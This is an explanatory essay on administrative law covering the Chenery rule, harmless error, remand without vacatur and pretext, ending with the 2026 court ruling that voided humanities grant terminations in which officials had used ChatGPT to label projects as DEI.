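In his 1943 dissent, Justice Black argued that the Commission had used its own judgment. It had found the plan unfair to investors after years of dealing with reorganisations, and he thought it could cite court decisions in support without giving up that judgment. He predicted that the Commission would merely rewrite its opinion. He also feared that judges who kept demanding more detailed findings would end up making policy themselves, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

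Black was right about the result but less convincing about the reasons, which had changed in substance. In 1941 the Commission relied on a legal rule that did not exist, whereas in 1945 it made an argument about managers' incentives that others could examine and dispute. Black's fear about judges is more convincing in hindsight. Stack reports that inadequate explanation remains one of the most common grounds for courts to reverse agencies, although that does not show how often judges are really objecting to the policy.

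In *Chenery Revisited*, Henry Friendly (1969), a federal appeals judge, rejected the assumption that there is a single rule. He concluded that courts had been using three separate principles, which he treated as tools of judicial discretion. He had hoped to find a sure guide for every case but came to doubt that one existed. On this reading, a defect in an agency's reasons does not automatically settle whether the case should go back to the agency.

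Murphy's *Chenery Unmasked* (2012) makes the broadest criticism of the rule and rejects Stack's constitutional premise. Murphy argues that judges made the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, so judges can change it. He also argues that later reasons can have value, and that courts sometimes accept them while pretending to follow the rule. He thinks courts should instead ask openly whether accepting a late reason is sensible in the particular case.

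Christopher Wright, then the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, gave an example at the Federalist Society's debate. A company comments on a proposed regulation, loses, and hires better lawyers for the appeal, who make a clearer argument. The agency's lawyers answer it, and their answer looks like an afterthought only because nobody had put the argument to the agency before. It seems harsh to hold the late answer against the agency, at least if it applies reasons the agency had already given. Levin, who supported the rule, suggested letting government lawyers show that a poorly expressed reason had been part of the agency's thinking all along.

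### When the right official gives the reasons late

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the late reasons came from the head of the agency. The case concerned DACA, a programme that protected about 700,000 people from deportation and let them work. They had come to the United States as children and had no legal right to stay. In 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended the programme because the Attorney General had advised her that it was illegal. A judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to improve it. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then wrote a memorandum that defended Duke's decision and added new policy reasons.

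All parties agreed that the Department of Homeland Security could end DACA, but Chief Justice Roberts held, for a five-justice majority, that it had done so unlawfully. An agency that loses in court can explain its original reasons more fully, or it can make a new decision for new reasons. Secretary Nielsen had left Acting Secretary Duke's decision in place, so the Court ignored any reasons that Duke had not given. It found the decision unlawful because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the right to work, or how far people had come to rely on the programme.

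Justice Kavanaugh objected that the ban on late reasons was meant for lawyers' arguments, not for those of the official in charge. This answers the argument from delegated power well, since Nielsen had the authority to end the programme herself. It answers Levin's point about deliberation less well, because Nielsen was defending a policy already being challenged in court. Roberts thought that requiring a new decision would assure the public that the reasons were more than convenient positions for a lawsuit. Nielsen could have met the requirement by announcing that she had considered the matter afresh and was ending the programme herself. That would have made her responsible for the choice, though critics can fairly call it a formality.

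### Britain and the European Union

English courts also set aside decisions that officials were free to reach. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they received under a national milk scheme. The minister could refer such complaints to an independent committee but refused, partly because he would be expected to act on its findings if it upheld the complaint. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to serve the purposes of the Act that created it, which did not include sparing him embarrassment. He then referred the complaint and the committee supported the farmers, but he declined to follow its advice, so the farmers, like Chenery, gained nothing from winning in court.

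English law differs greatly from *Chenery* in having no general duty to give reasons. Where a statute requires reasons, judges are wary of later additions. In *Ermakov*, a 1996 homelessness case, the Court of Appeal said that an authority may normally use later evidence to clarify its stated reasons, but not to replace them.

The EU treaties go further than American law by requiring reasons for legislation as well as for individual decisions. The EU's Court of Justice expects an institution that makes a decision harming someone to give that person its reasons at the same time. The institution generally cannot give them for the first time in court. In 2011 the Court annulled a €45 million fine on the oil company Elf Aquitaine because the European Commission had not properly explained why it rejected the company's defence.

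EU judges treat the duty to state reasons as separate from whether those reasons are correct. An institution can therefore explain itself clearly enough to satisfy the duty and still lose because it got the facts or the law wrong. Elf Aquitaine won solely because the explanation it was given was inadequate, and it did not have to prove that it was innocent.

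## When courts excuse faulty reasoning because the result would be the same

An agency that loses under the *Chenery* rule can often still argue that its mistake made no difference. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 seems to support this argument, because it requires courts reviewing agency decisions to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error". An error is *prejudicial* if it harmed the person complaining, usually by affecting the result. Otherwise it is harmless, and an appeal court in an ordinary civil case would let the judgment stand.

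The two rules conflict when a court expects the agency to reach the same result again. Under *Chenery*, the court still sends a badly reasoned decision back, whereas under the civil rule, applied in full, that expectation would be a reason to uphold the decision.

### *Sanders* and *Calcutt*

In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a veteran named Woodrow Sanders sought disability benefits for an eye that he said a bazooka explosion had damaged in the Second World War. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused his claim without properly telling him which evidence he had to supply. A lower court presumed that this kind of failure was prejudicial unless the Department proved otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption and applied the ordinary civil rule that the person challenging a decision must normally show that the error harmed him, which Sanders had not done.

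In *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to excuse an agency's faulty reasoning on the ground that the result would be the same. Harry Calcutt had run a Michigan bank whose biggest borrower, a group of 19 family businesses, stopped repaying loans of $38 million. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) found that he had mishandled the loans and concealed problems with them. It barred him from banking and fined him $125,000.

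An appeals court decided that the FDIC had made two legal mistakes. It had not asked whether Calcutt was the proximate cause of the bank's losses, which means roughly whether the losses followed directly enough from his actions, and it had blamed him for too many of them. The FDIC had counted $30,000 written off on one loan, $6.4 million lost on others, and the cost of investigators and lawyers. The appeals court thought he was responsible for the $30,000 and part of the $6.4 million, but not for the investigators and lawyers. It upheld both penalties anyway, because it thought the evidence supported them and sending the case back to the FDIC would be a useless formality.

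The Supreme Court reversed, and even the government's lawyers agreed that the case should have gone back to the FDIC. The law didn't require the FDIC to punish Calcutt or to choose these penalties, so nobody could be sure what it would do with a shorter list of losses. The Court accepted that a remand may be unnecessary when there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about the outcome, for example when the law required the agency to act as it did.

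The Court did not mention *Chenery* in *Sanders* or prejudicial error in *Calcutt*. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor who has long argued for excusing more mistakes, describes the confusion in Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA*. All the federal appeals courts had been excusing some agency errors despite *Chenery*, usually minor factual mistakes. More controversially, they also excused serious errors when the evidence for the result was very strong. Such rulings are most common in immigration and disability cases.

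### The marketing plans that the FDA ignored

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot allow the sale of a new tobacco product, a category that includes most e-cigarettes, unless the sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA told manufacturers that their marketing plans, which describe how they will keep products away from children, would be "critical" to their applications. More than 500 companies then applied to sell over 6.5 million products, according to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions*.

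Triton and Vapetasia made bottled e-cigarette liquids in fruit, sweet and dessert flavours. The FDA refused their applications because they had not shown that these flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour. It did not evaluate their marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency", since no plan it had seen had been enough to offset the risk to young people. The National Law Review reports that the Eleventh Circuit ruled against the FDA in 2022 over a similar omission, while six other appeals courts upheld refusals.

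Triton and Vapetasia's case reached the Supreme Court as *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). By then the FDA no longer disputed that it had been wrong to ignore the plans, but it said the error was harmless because it had since read almost identical plans from other manufacturers and refused those applications too. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had rejected this argument because it read *Calcutt* to mean that an agency's error is harmless only if the law would have required the same result anyway.

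The Supreme Court (2025) unanimously held that this reading was too broad. A remand is also unnecessary when the error clearly "had no bearing" on the procedure or substance of the decision, as when an agency relies on many factual findings and one is wrong. The Court said there could be further exceptions. It also held that courts should adapt the civil rule to administrative law and its practice of remanding, because taking "due account" of a rule does not mean applying all of it.

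The Court called the rest of the problem "vexing" and left it open. It did not say how confident a court must be that the result would have been the same, or exactly what a challenger must prove. It also did not decide whether the FDA's own error was harmless, because the FDA had stopped asking it to. But it suggested that the FDA wanted too much leniency in arguing that a challenger must prove that an error had a "substantial bearing" on the decision. The Court preferred Friendly's view that judges should generally remand even if there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by different reasoning.

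It added that the FDA had found no case in which the Court had excused a mistake about the law because of what the agency decided later. Bagley rightly finds this remark puzzling, because the FDA's mistake was to break its promise to read the plans, and no statute had required that promise.

The case then went back to the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the companies asked the full court to hear argument on harmless error, according to Mealey's *E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (2025). On July 13 the FDA told the court that it would review the plans voluntarily, according to Mealey's *FDA Plans Voluntary Review Of E-Liquid Products After High Court Victory* (2025). The agency suspended its refusals of applications from these two companies and five others, reopened the applications and asked the court to wait. The court put the cases on hold without deciding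 whether the error was harmless, according to Vaping360's *FDA Continues War on Vaping, Now with Fifth Circuit Help*.

### Remand without setting the decision aside

Courts can also take a middle course between excusing an error and cancelling the decision. In a *remand without vacatur*, the court finds the decision unlawful and sends it back to the agency, but leaves it in force while the agency reconsiders. Normally, a court that remands a decision also sets it aside, so it has no legal force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit sometimes remands without vacatur. Under its usual test, from a 1993 case about fees for nuclear licences, the court considers how serious the defect is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause.

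Suppose an agency limits the amount of a chemical that factories may put into a river, but explains the figure badly. If the court cancels the limit, factories can discharge as much as they like for the year it takes the agency to write a better explanation. The court can prevent this by leaving the limit in place while the agency writes one. If the court called the error harmless, the limit would also stay, but the agency would not have to improve its explanation.

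Critics of the practice point out that the Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful decisions, and that an agency has little reason to reconsider a decision quickly while it is still in force. The practice also seems much harder to justify when the decision is a penalty. For example, Calcutt would have remained banned from banking while the FDIC reconsidered his case.

### "Highly likely" in England and Wales

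English judges used to refuse a remedy on this ground only if the result would "inevitably" have been the same, and even then they could choose to grant one. Parliament changed this in 2015. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 now requires the High Court to refuse relief if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless there are reasons of exceptional public interest to grant it. Judges can also apply this test when deciding whether a claim may go ahead.

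Crummey's *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference*, the fullest attack on the section, gives the example of a council that approves a shopping mall without consulting local residents. If the judge thinks that the council would very probably have approved it anyway, the residents lose, although the council broke the law. Four of the decided cases that Crummey discusses show how the test works:

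| Case | The error | Was the same outcome highly likely? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Public and Commercial Services Union* (2017) | A minister left a union out of a consultation on civil servants' compensation | No | For the union |
| *Hoare* (2017) | A council wrongly thought that changes to a neighbourhood plan were consistent with its wider policy | Yes | For the council |
| *Balajigari* (2019) | The Home Secretary refused four migrants permanent residence over their tax returns without letting them explain | No | For the migrants |
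| *Shropshire and Wrekin Fire Authority* (2019) | The Home Secretary applied the wrong legal test when transferring control of fire services | Yes | For the Home Secretary |

In these four cases, the people who had been denied a say won, and those who complained that an official had misunderstood something lost. This pattern is not a reliable rule, because judges have also found that councils' misreadings of planning policy could have changed the result. In 2018 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the section covers mistakes of substance as well as procedure.

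Whether a court excuses faulty reasoning depends heavily on the evidence. In the union's case, the judge said that courts should be sceptical when officials who have broken the law speculate about what they would otherwise have done. In an earlier case, *Logan*, the judge thought courts should normally rely on material that existed when the official made the decision. Otherwise a public body could defeat most claims by declaring that obeying the law would have changed nothing. In *Balajigari*, the Court of Appeal doubted whether the new test was very different from the old one.

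### Do procedures matter only for their results?

The case for excusing harmless errors rests on the assumptions that procedures exist only to produce correct outcomes, that courts can predict how a new decision would come out, and that making one would waste time and money.

The legal scholar D.J. Galligan defined fair procedures as those that lead to people being treated according to the proper standards. On this view, a hearing matters because officials who listen to people make fewer mistakes, so nothing of value is lost if the result was right without one.

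Crummey replies that this leaves out much of what a fair procedure does. Letting people take part treats them as responsible citizens with a role in governing themselves, and publicly affirms that they count as equals. The council in the shopping mall example denied the residents both forms of respect, however the vote would have gone. Few people would be content with a criminal trial in which the defendant was presumed guilty, even if he would have been convicted anyway. In 1924, an English court quashed a driving conviction because the magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm acting against the defendant in a civil case. The magistrates had not consulted the clerk, but the court thought that people must be able to see that justice is done.

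Judges sometimes value a procedure both because it lets the people affected have their say and because it contributes to better policy. The Fifth Circuit gave both reasons for public comment in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), where e-cigarette companies won because the FDA had adopted its test for flavoured products without first inviting comments. Winning did not give the companies permission to sell anything, as their own lawyers acknowledge in Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*.

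Crummey's reply is convincing about hearings and consultation, but it is less relevant to *Calcutt*, because the FDIC had held a seven-day hearing at which Calcutt testified, and its mistake was misreading a statute. Crummey also argues only that an unfair procedure is always unjust in one respect, and accepts that cost or delay could sometimes outweigh that injustice.

### Can a court predict the second decision?

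The FDA's later decisions show why courts should be wary of confidently predicting what an agency would decide. In 2021 the FDA's position was that limits on marketing and access could not save a weak application for a flavoured product. In May 2026 it approved four flavoured products made by Glas, including one blueberry and one mango. Petrikovsky and Hull (2026) explain in *The Battle over Flavor* that Glas had not shown that its flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did, but the FDA approved the products because Glas had age-verification technology that restricted who could use its devices.

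Triton's plan might still have failed. Triton sold bottled liquid for other companies' devices, so it could not easily have locked those devices. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the FDA's refusal of another company, VDX, after the agency had read VDX's plan and found nothing new in it. But a judge who had accepted in 2025 that no plan could ever make a difference would have been wrong within about a year.

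The separation of powers is another reason not to excuse an agency's faulty reasoning, even if judges could predict perfectly what the agency would decide. Congress gave the decision to the agency, and a court's prediction cannot take its place. In *Calcutt*, the Supreme Court said that treating the outcome as settled in advance would deny the FDIC the flexibility Congress had allowed it.

This reply is strongest when the agency has never made the judgment the law requires. For example, the FDIC had never considered whether to ban Calcutt for the smaller set of losses. The reply is much weaker when the agency made the judgment but got one minor fact wrong, because upholding the decision then respects the agency's choice. It is also harder to defend when the agency itself asks the court to excuse the error, as the FDA did. The best answer is that the request came from the agency's lawyers,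 and *Chenery* does not let them make the agency's decision.

### Would deciding again be a waste?

The British government said that people were using judicial review to delay "perfectly reasonable decisions", at a cost to taxpayers and the economy. Of the 170 responses to its consultation, 132 opposed the new test, including that of the senior judges, and 17 supported it.

Suppose judges refuse relief whenever they are 90 per cent sure that a lawful decision would have had the same result, and they are right 90 per cent of the time. Of every 100 people they turn away, 10 would have got a different result, and nobody will ever know which 10. Reopening all 100 cases would help those 10 but repeat the other 90 needlessly. That might be wasteful for parking permits but well worthwhile for deportations, and a single threshold of "highly likely" does not distinguish between them.

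Bagley argues that excusing more errors would do little to make agencies careless, because officials have other reasons to do their work properly and few would count on a lawyer rescuing a bad decision years later. This is plausible for a major regulation that officials expect someone to challenge, but less reassuring for immigration and disability decisions, which Bagley himself says are sometimes of poor quality.

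Arguing about whether an error mattered can also take years. In 2021 the FDA refused Triton's application without reading its marketing plan, "for the sake of efficiency". It spent the next four years in litigation, then agreed to read the plan.

### When the model gives the same answer

Suppose a licensing agency scores applications with a computer model and refuses any that score below 50. The law forbids the agency to hold past complaints against applicants, but the model's inputs include them. Dana, who once complained about the agency, scores 41. When she sues, the agency runs the same version of the model on her application without the complaint, and she scores 44.

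This agency has far better evidence than the FDA had. The FDA relied on its decisions about other companies, while this agency has repeated Dana's own assessment with one change. The agency also isn't inventing a new reason, because the lawful inputs were in the model from the start. A British judge would probably refuse Dana relief. An American judge could compare her complaint to one unsound finding among many and also refuse relief.

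As with Ana's employer, the rerun proves less if an official made the final decision after seeing the score, or if the model gives different answers on different runs. If Dana fails in 97 runs out of 100, the agency has shown that her refusal was highly likely but has not removed "the slightest uncertainty". If the agency gives licences to the 200 highest scorers, it has to rerun every application, because removing complaints changes other applicants' scores too.

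Rerunning the model also does not help when an agency fails to consider something relevant, as the FDA did. Removing an input shows what the result would be without a factor the agency should have ignored, but if the model was not designed to process marketing plans, rerunning it cannot show how considering one would have affected the result.

Even a conclusive rerun undermines the argument that a remand would be wasteful. If the agency can score Dana again in a minute, a remand takes little work, and an official with the power to refuse her can then do so on lawful grounds. The court therefore has a good reason to send the case back, unless a valid regulation makes the score binding and leaves officials no choice.

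## Stated reasons that are not the real reasons

The *Chenery* rule and the law on harmless error both start from the reasons a decision-maker gave, so neither works well if those reasons are made up. A stated reason that is not the real one is a *pretext*, like the loan officer's claim that his branch had stopped making car loans.

A bad reason is not a pretext if the decision-maker honestly held it. Suppose a manager dismisses a 60-year-old warehouse worker for stealing a laptop, and the laptop turns up a week later in a cupboard. The manager was wrong and perhaps careless, but theft was still her reason if she believed he had taken it. It was a pretext if she had hidden the laptop herself because she wanted somebody younger. In discrimination cases, federal appeals courts generally ask whether the employer believed its reason, not whether the reason was correct. Some also expect that belief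 to rest on particular facts the employer knew at the time.

A pretext can also be true. An older worker may have stolen a laptop, but if the manager gives younger workers who steal only a warning, the theft does not explain why the older worker lost his job.

Pretext is irrelevant under rules that do not depend on the actual reason for a decision. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes drug officers in Washington stopped a car for traffic offences and saw crack cocaine inside. The men in the car argued that the traffic offences were an excuse. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the stop was a reasonable seizure because the officers had seen real offences, whatever they were hoping to find. It added that someone the police stopped because of his race could still bring a claim of unequal treatment.

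### Proving pretext against an employer

Few employers admit to discrimination, so the Supreme Court gave employees an indirect way to prove it in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, had lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in St Louis. He then took part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant with stalled cars. When the company advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it rejected him because of the protest. The Court set out three steps for such cases:

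1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority and was qualified for an open job, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer offers a lawful reason. It has to produce some evidence for this reason but does not have to persuade the court that it is the true one.
3. The applicant tries to prove that the reason is a pretext.

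The Court accepted that a company may refuse to hire someone who has illegally obstructed its business. But Green was entitled to show that McDonnell Douglas had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparable. Such comparisons are still among the best evidence of pretext, but Green lost when the case went back to the trial court.

A harder case arises when an employee proves that the employer's stated reason is false but cannot prove the real one. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a halfway house in Missouri had demoted and then dismissed Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander, supposedly for breaking its rules. The trial judge rejected that explanation, finding that colleagues had received lighter punishment for worse violations and that Hicks's boss had provoked a final quarrel to get rid of him. But the judge thought the boss might simply have disliked Hicks,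 and ruled for the employer.

The Supreme Court upheld that approach by five votes to four. Title VII prohibits discrimination, and an employer that lies to hide a personal grudge has not discriminated. An employee must therefore prove "both that the reason was false, and that discrimination was the real reason". Justice Souter objected in dissent that this rewards employers for lying, since an employee who disproves the stated reason can still lose because of a reason the employer never gave.

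*Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000) limited the effect of *Hicks*. Roger Reeves was 57 when a manufacturer dismissed him, allegedly for keeping poor attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate, and that a manager had told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower. A jury believed him, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. Under *Hicks*, a jury that disbelieves the employer doesn't have to find discrimination, but *Reeves* held that it may infer discrimination from the lie, usually without further evidence, because people often lie to hide guilt.

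British law treats employees like Hicks better. Under the Equality Act, once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. If the tribunal rejected the employer's explanation, the employer would have to persuade it that a grudge was the real reason, which would usually mean admitting to the grudge.

### The census question

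A private employer's false explanation does not by itself prove that the employer acted unlawfully. Federal agencies, however, must give adequate reasons for their decisions, and in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) a false reason was enough for the challengers to win.

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask everybody whether they were US citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. A group of states, cities and advocacy groups sued, fearing that immigrant households would not return the form and that their areas would lose seats in Congress and federal money.

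The government won on most points. Five justices held that the Constitution allowed the question and that Ross had made a reasonable choice on the evidence, even though the Census Bureau had advised him that existing government records would give better data. If he had given an honest reason of his own, the Court might well have upheld the question.

But Chief Justice Roberts then joined the four justices on the other side to hold that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Ross had begun exploring a citizenship question soon after taking office, long before the Justice Department asked for one. His staff had looked for an agency to make the request, trying the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office first. When the Justice Department finally asked, it showed little interest in whether other data would serve its purpose. Roberts quoted Friendly's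 line that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

The Court did not identify the real reason or find it illegal. An employee in Hicks's position would have lost on the same proof. The outcomes differ because agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine why they acted, and an invented reason prevents that.

Justice Thomas complained in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He expected opponents of every policy to search for hidden motives. The majority tried to prevent that by accepting that an official may arrive with a policy already in mind and may have reasons besides the one he states. Courts also normally refuse to look behind an agency's records without strong evidence of bad faith. The ruling is therefore narrow, and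 few challengers will find emails as useful as those of Ross's staff. It still had a considerable practical effect, because the government had to print the forms and dropped the question two weeks later.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds books, archives, museums and other scholarly work. In the first three days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that an official who had worked at the agency for about two decades could remember only a couple of earlier terminations, both because the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

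One version of the letter to grantees gave three reasons for ending the grant: it no longer served the agency's priorities, it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and it was subject to a presidential order to cut activities that no statute required. Nobody had checked whether any of the recipients had broken their terms. The letter did not mention diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

Yet DEI was the main reason. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with it, and the Endowment's staff had rated each Biden-era grant's connection to DEI as high, medium, low or none. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, both in their twenties, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up inside the White House to cut spending. Neither had any experience of government, grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions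 for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and put some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

Fox then took the grants that the staff had found unconnected with DEI and pasted the short description of each from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT, with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a "Yes" or "No" and an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or the expert reviews.

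Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". The Endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that a chatbot had written these rationales. He asked the two men to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". They rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

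Little of this was known when the grantees first sued. The government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned DOGE, keyword searches or ChatGPT. McMahon ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more. She relied on the census case, reasoning that a court cannot tell whether an agency's stated reasons are genuine if it sees only the papers the agency selects. (Some messages between the officials had deleted themselves automatically, but she found the surviving evidence "damning enough" without them.)

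By the time McMahon ruled, the government no longer disputed that officials had ended grants because of a perceived connection with DEI, and argued that this was a lawful reason. The outcome therefore did not depend on whether the letters were a pretext, although they look like an obvious one.

### Why the ChatGPT defence failed

The government also suggested that if the grants were sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to the excuses of lawyers who file briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented.

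She reasoned that ChatGPT was applying DOGE's test, because DOGE had selected the tool and written the question, which contained the criterion. DOGE had then used the answers to decide which grants to end. Fox called the answers an intermediate step, but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. When lawyers questioned him under oath, he defended the answers. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War. When asked why it counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race."

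McMahon held that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". That is surely right on these facts, and would have been even if Fox had been less frank under oath, because an official who is barred from sorting grants by viewpoint cannot avoid the rule by having someone else sort them to his specification.

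In the humanities case, the official's question showed the intention to discriminate. The ruling would be harder to apply if he had asked a neutral question. Suppose he asks a model which projects are behind schedule, and the model, for reasons nobody has noticed, tends to pick those about Black history. Nobody involved has a forbidden purpose. The nearest precedent is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), where a personnel manager with no bias of her own dismissed an army reservist because of complaints from supervisors who resented his military duties. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable for the supervisors' hostility. But its test required that they had intended to get him dismissed, and a court would struggle to find any such intention in a chatbot. The Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination, so a challenger might have to show that officials had learned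 of the pattern and kept using the model because of it.

### Apt and absurd labels

Many of the answers were silly. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the laws of ancient Rome, a museum of ornamental metalwork, old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments to change their building codes. The answer about the plastics history ran well past the character limit and mentioned DEI only in a hashtag at the end.

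Others were reasonable enough. A documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust and a study of deaths at government boarding schools for Native American children do relate to themes people discuss under the heading of DEI, and McMahon acknowledged that these grants had at least some logical relationship to what the administration disliked.

A more accurate classifier would not have made the government's decisions lawful. The First Amendment forbids the government to withdraw support from private speakers because it dislikes their views, even if it has identified those views correctly. The documentary's makers therefore had as good a claim as the people restoring the Dutch house, although a better classifier would have spared the house and not the documentary.

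The government opposed letting the grantees sue as a group, arguing that the court would have to examine each grant separately to see whether its DEI label was accurate. McMahon replied that many labels were plainly wrong, and added, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." Once a grant had the label, DOGE marked it for termination.

She relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), where the same point helped someone the government had misjudged. Other police officers saw Jeffrey Heffernan, a New Jersey detective, picking up a campaign sign supporting the mayor's opponent, and his superiors demoted him to foot patrol for taking sides. He was only fetching the sign for his bedridden mother. The city argued that it could not have violated his political freedom because he had not been exercising it. The Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that the city's reason for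 demoting him was what counted, even though it rested on a mistake. Heffernan's case is like that of the Dutch house, while the case of a detective who really had been campaigning would be like that of the documentary.

Under the criterion, ChatGPT gave different answers for two grants that both concerned veterans. One would have paid for discussions of Chinese Americans' experiences in American wars, and ChatGPT returned "Yes". The other was for veterans and residents of West Texas to read war literature together, and ChatGPT returned "No", explaining that the project "focuses on veterans". An employee can make this kind of comparison under *McDonnell Douglas*, and here the decision-makers had recorded it in a spreadsheet.

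A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant, however. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, 1,057 of them labelled DEI. It kept only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archives such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled the grants without the DEI label because they were "Biden grants", and held that this was also unlawful because it penalised a perceived political association. The government therefore lacked the lawful reason it would have needed for a same-decision defence, the argument that it would have ended nearly all these grants whatever ChatGPT answered.

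### What the court decided

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because they were based on the DEI label and the link with Biden. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as criteria. And DOGE had no authority to make them, because Congress had given power over grants to the Endowment's chairman. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from ending the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money at once, and the Endowment may still end a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant.

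The judge left the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided. The grantees had argued that ending grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary and capricious, the standard from *State Farm*. But two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants, and winning on them would have added nothing to the remedy. She harshly criticized the undefined criterion, the very short descriptions and the lack of review, but did not hold that any of these would have made the decision unlawful if the criterion had been proper.

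The government appealed on July 6, and the case was ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

The finding that DOGE lacked authority looks more secure than the First Amendment ruling, because it does not depend on anybody's view of DEI and the evidence for it includes McDonald's own email. The First Amendment ruling faces the objection that governments may choose what to pay for. McMahon answered that Congress had already made that choice by telling the Endowment to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. A subtler objection is that the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" is about a topic rather than a viewpoint, since an essay attacking DEI relates to it as much as one praising it. But DOGE announced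 that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", which is hard to describe as neutral between viewpoints.

The equal protection ruling may be the most vulnerable on appeal. Fox sorted projects by the race or sex of the people they were about, which can differ from the grantee's. A white historian, for example, can write about the Colfax Massacre. McMahon treated this sorting as classifying by race, and in ordinary language it is. But according to the Supreme Court passage she quotes, the guarantee protects people from unequal treatment because of their own race, and an appeals court could decide that the grantees were not treated unequally for that reason.

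### Studies that appeared not to exist

A few months later, a ruling on health grants concerned a different fault. Since 2010 Congress has paid for local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy, with methods ranging from encouraging abstinence to teaching about contraception. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services invited applications on new terms that favoured abstinence. Hennepin County in Minnesota sued, along with other counties, a sex-education charity and a branch of Planned Parenthood.

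Judge Christopher Cooper suspended the new terms while the case continues, calling them "likely arbitrary and capricious". Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) quotes a report of his findings on the evidence. Of seven articles the department had cited, two appeared to be invented, and three others were not in the journals named in the citations. Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is not a finding that anyone had used AI.

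The department had not shown support for its policy, but these findings do not make abstinence an improper ground in the way that disfavoured opinions are. The department may have believed in the policy and been careless about the footnotes, in which case it honestly held a bad reason. If officials had chosen the policy first and then asked a chatbot for studies to support it, the citations would be closer to a pretext. The judge did not need to know which had happened, because an agency cannot rely on a study that does not exist, just as the Securities and Exchange Commission could not rely on a nonexistent legal rule in the first *Chenery* case.

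Better support could fix one of these faults but not the other. The health department could look for real studies and try again, although it would still have to answer the counties' other argument, that Congress had required a range of methods. But even if DOGE had defined DEI precisely, read every application and written ten careful pages on each, terminating the 1,057 humanities grants would still have violated the First Amendment.

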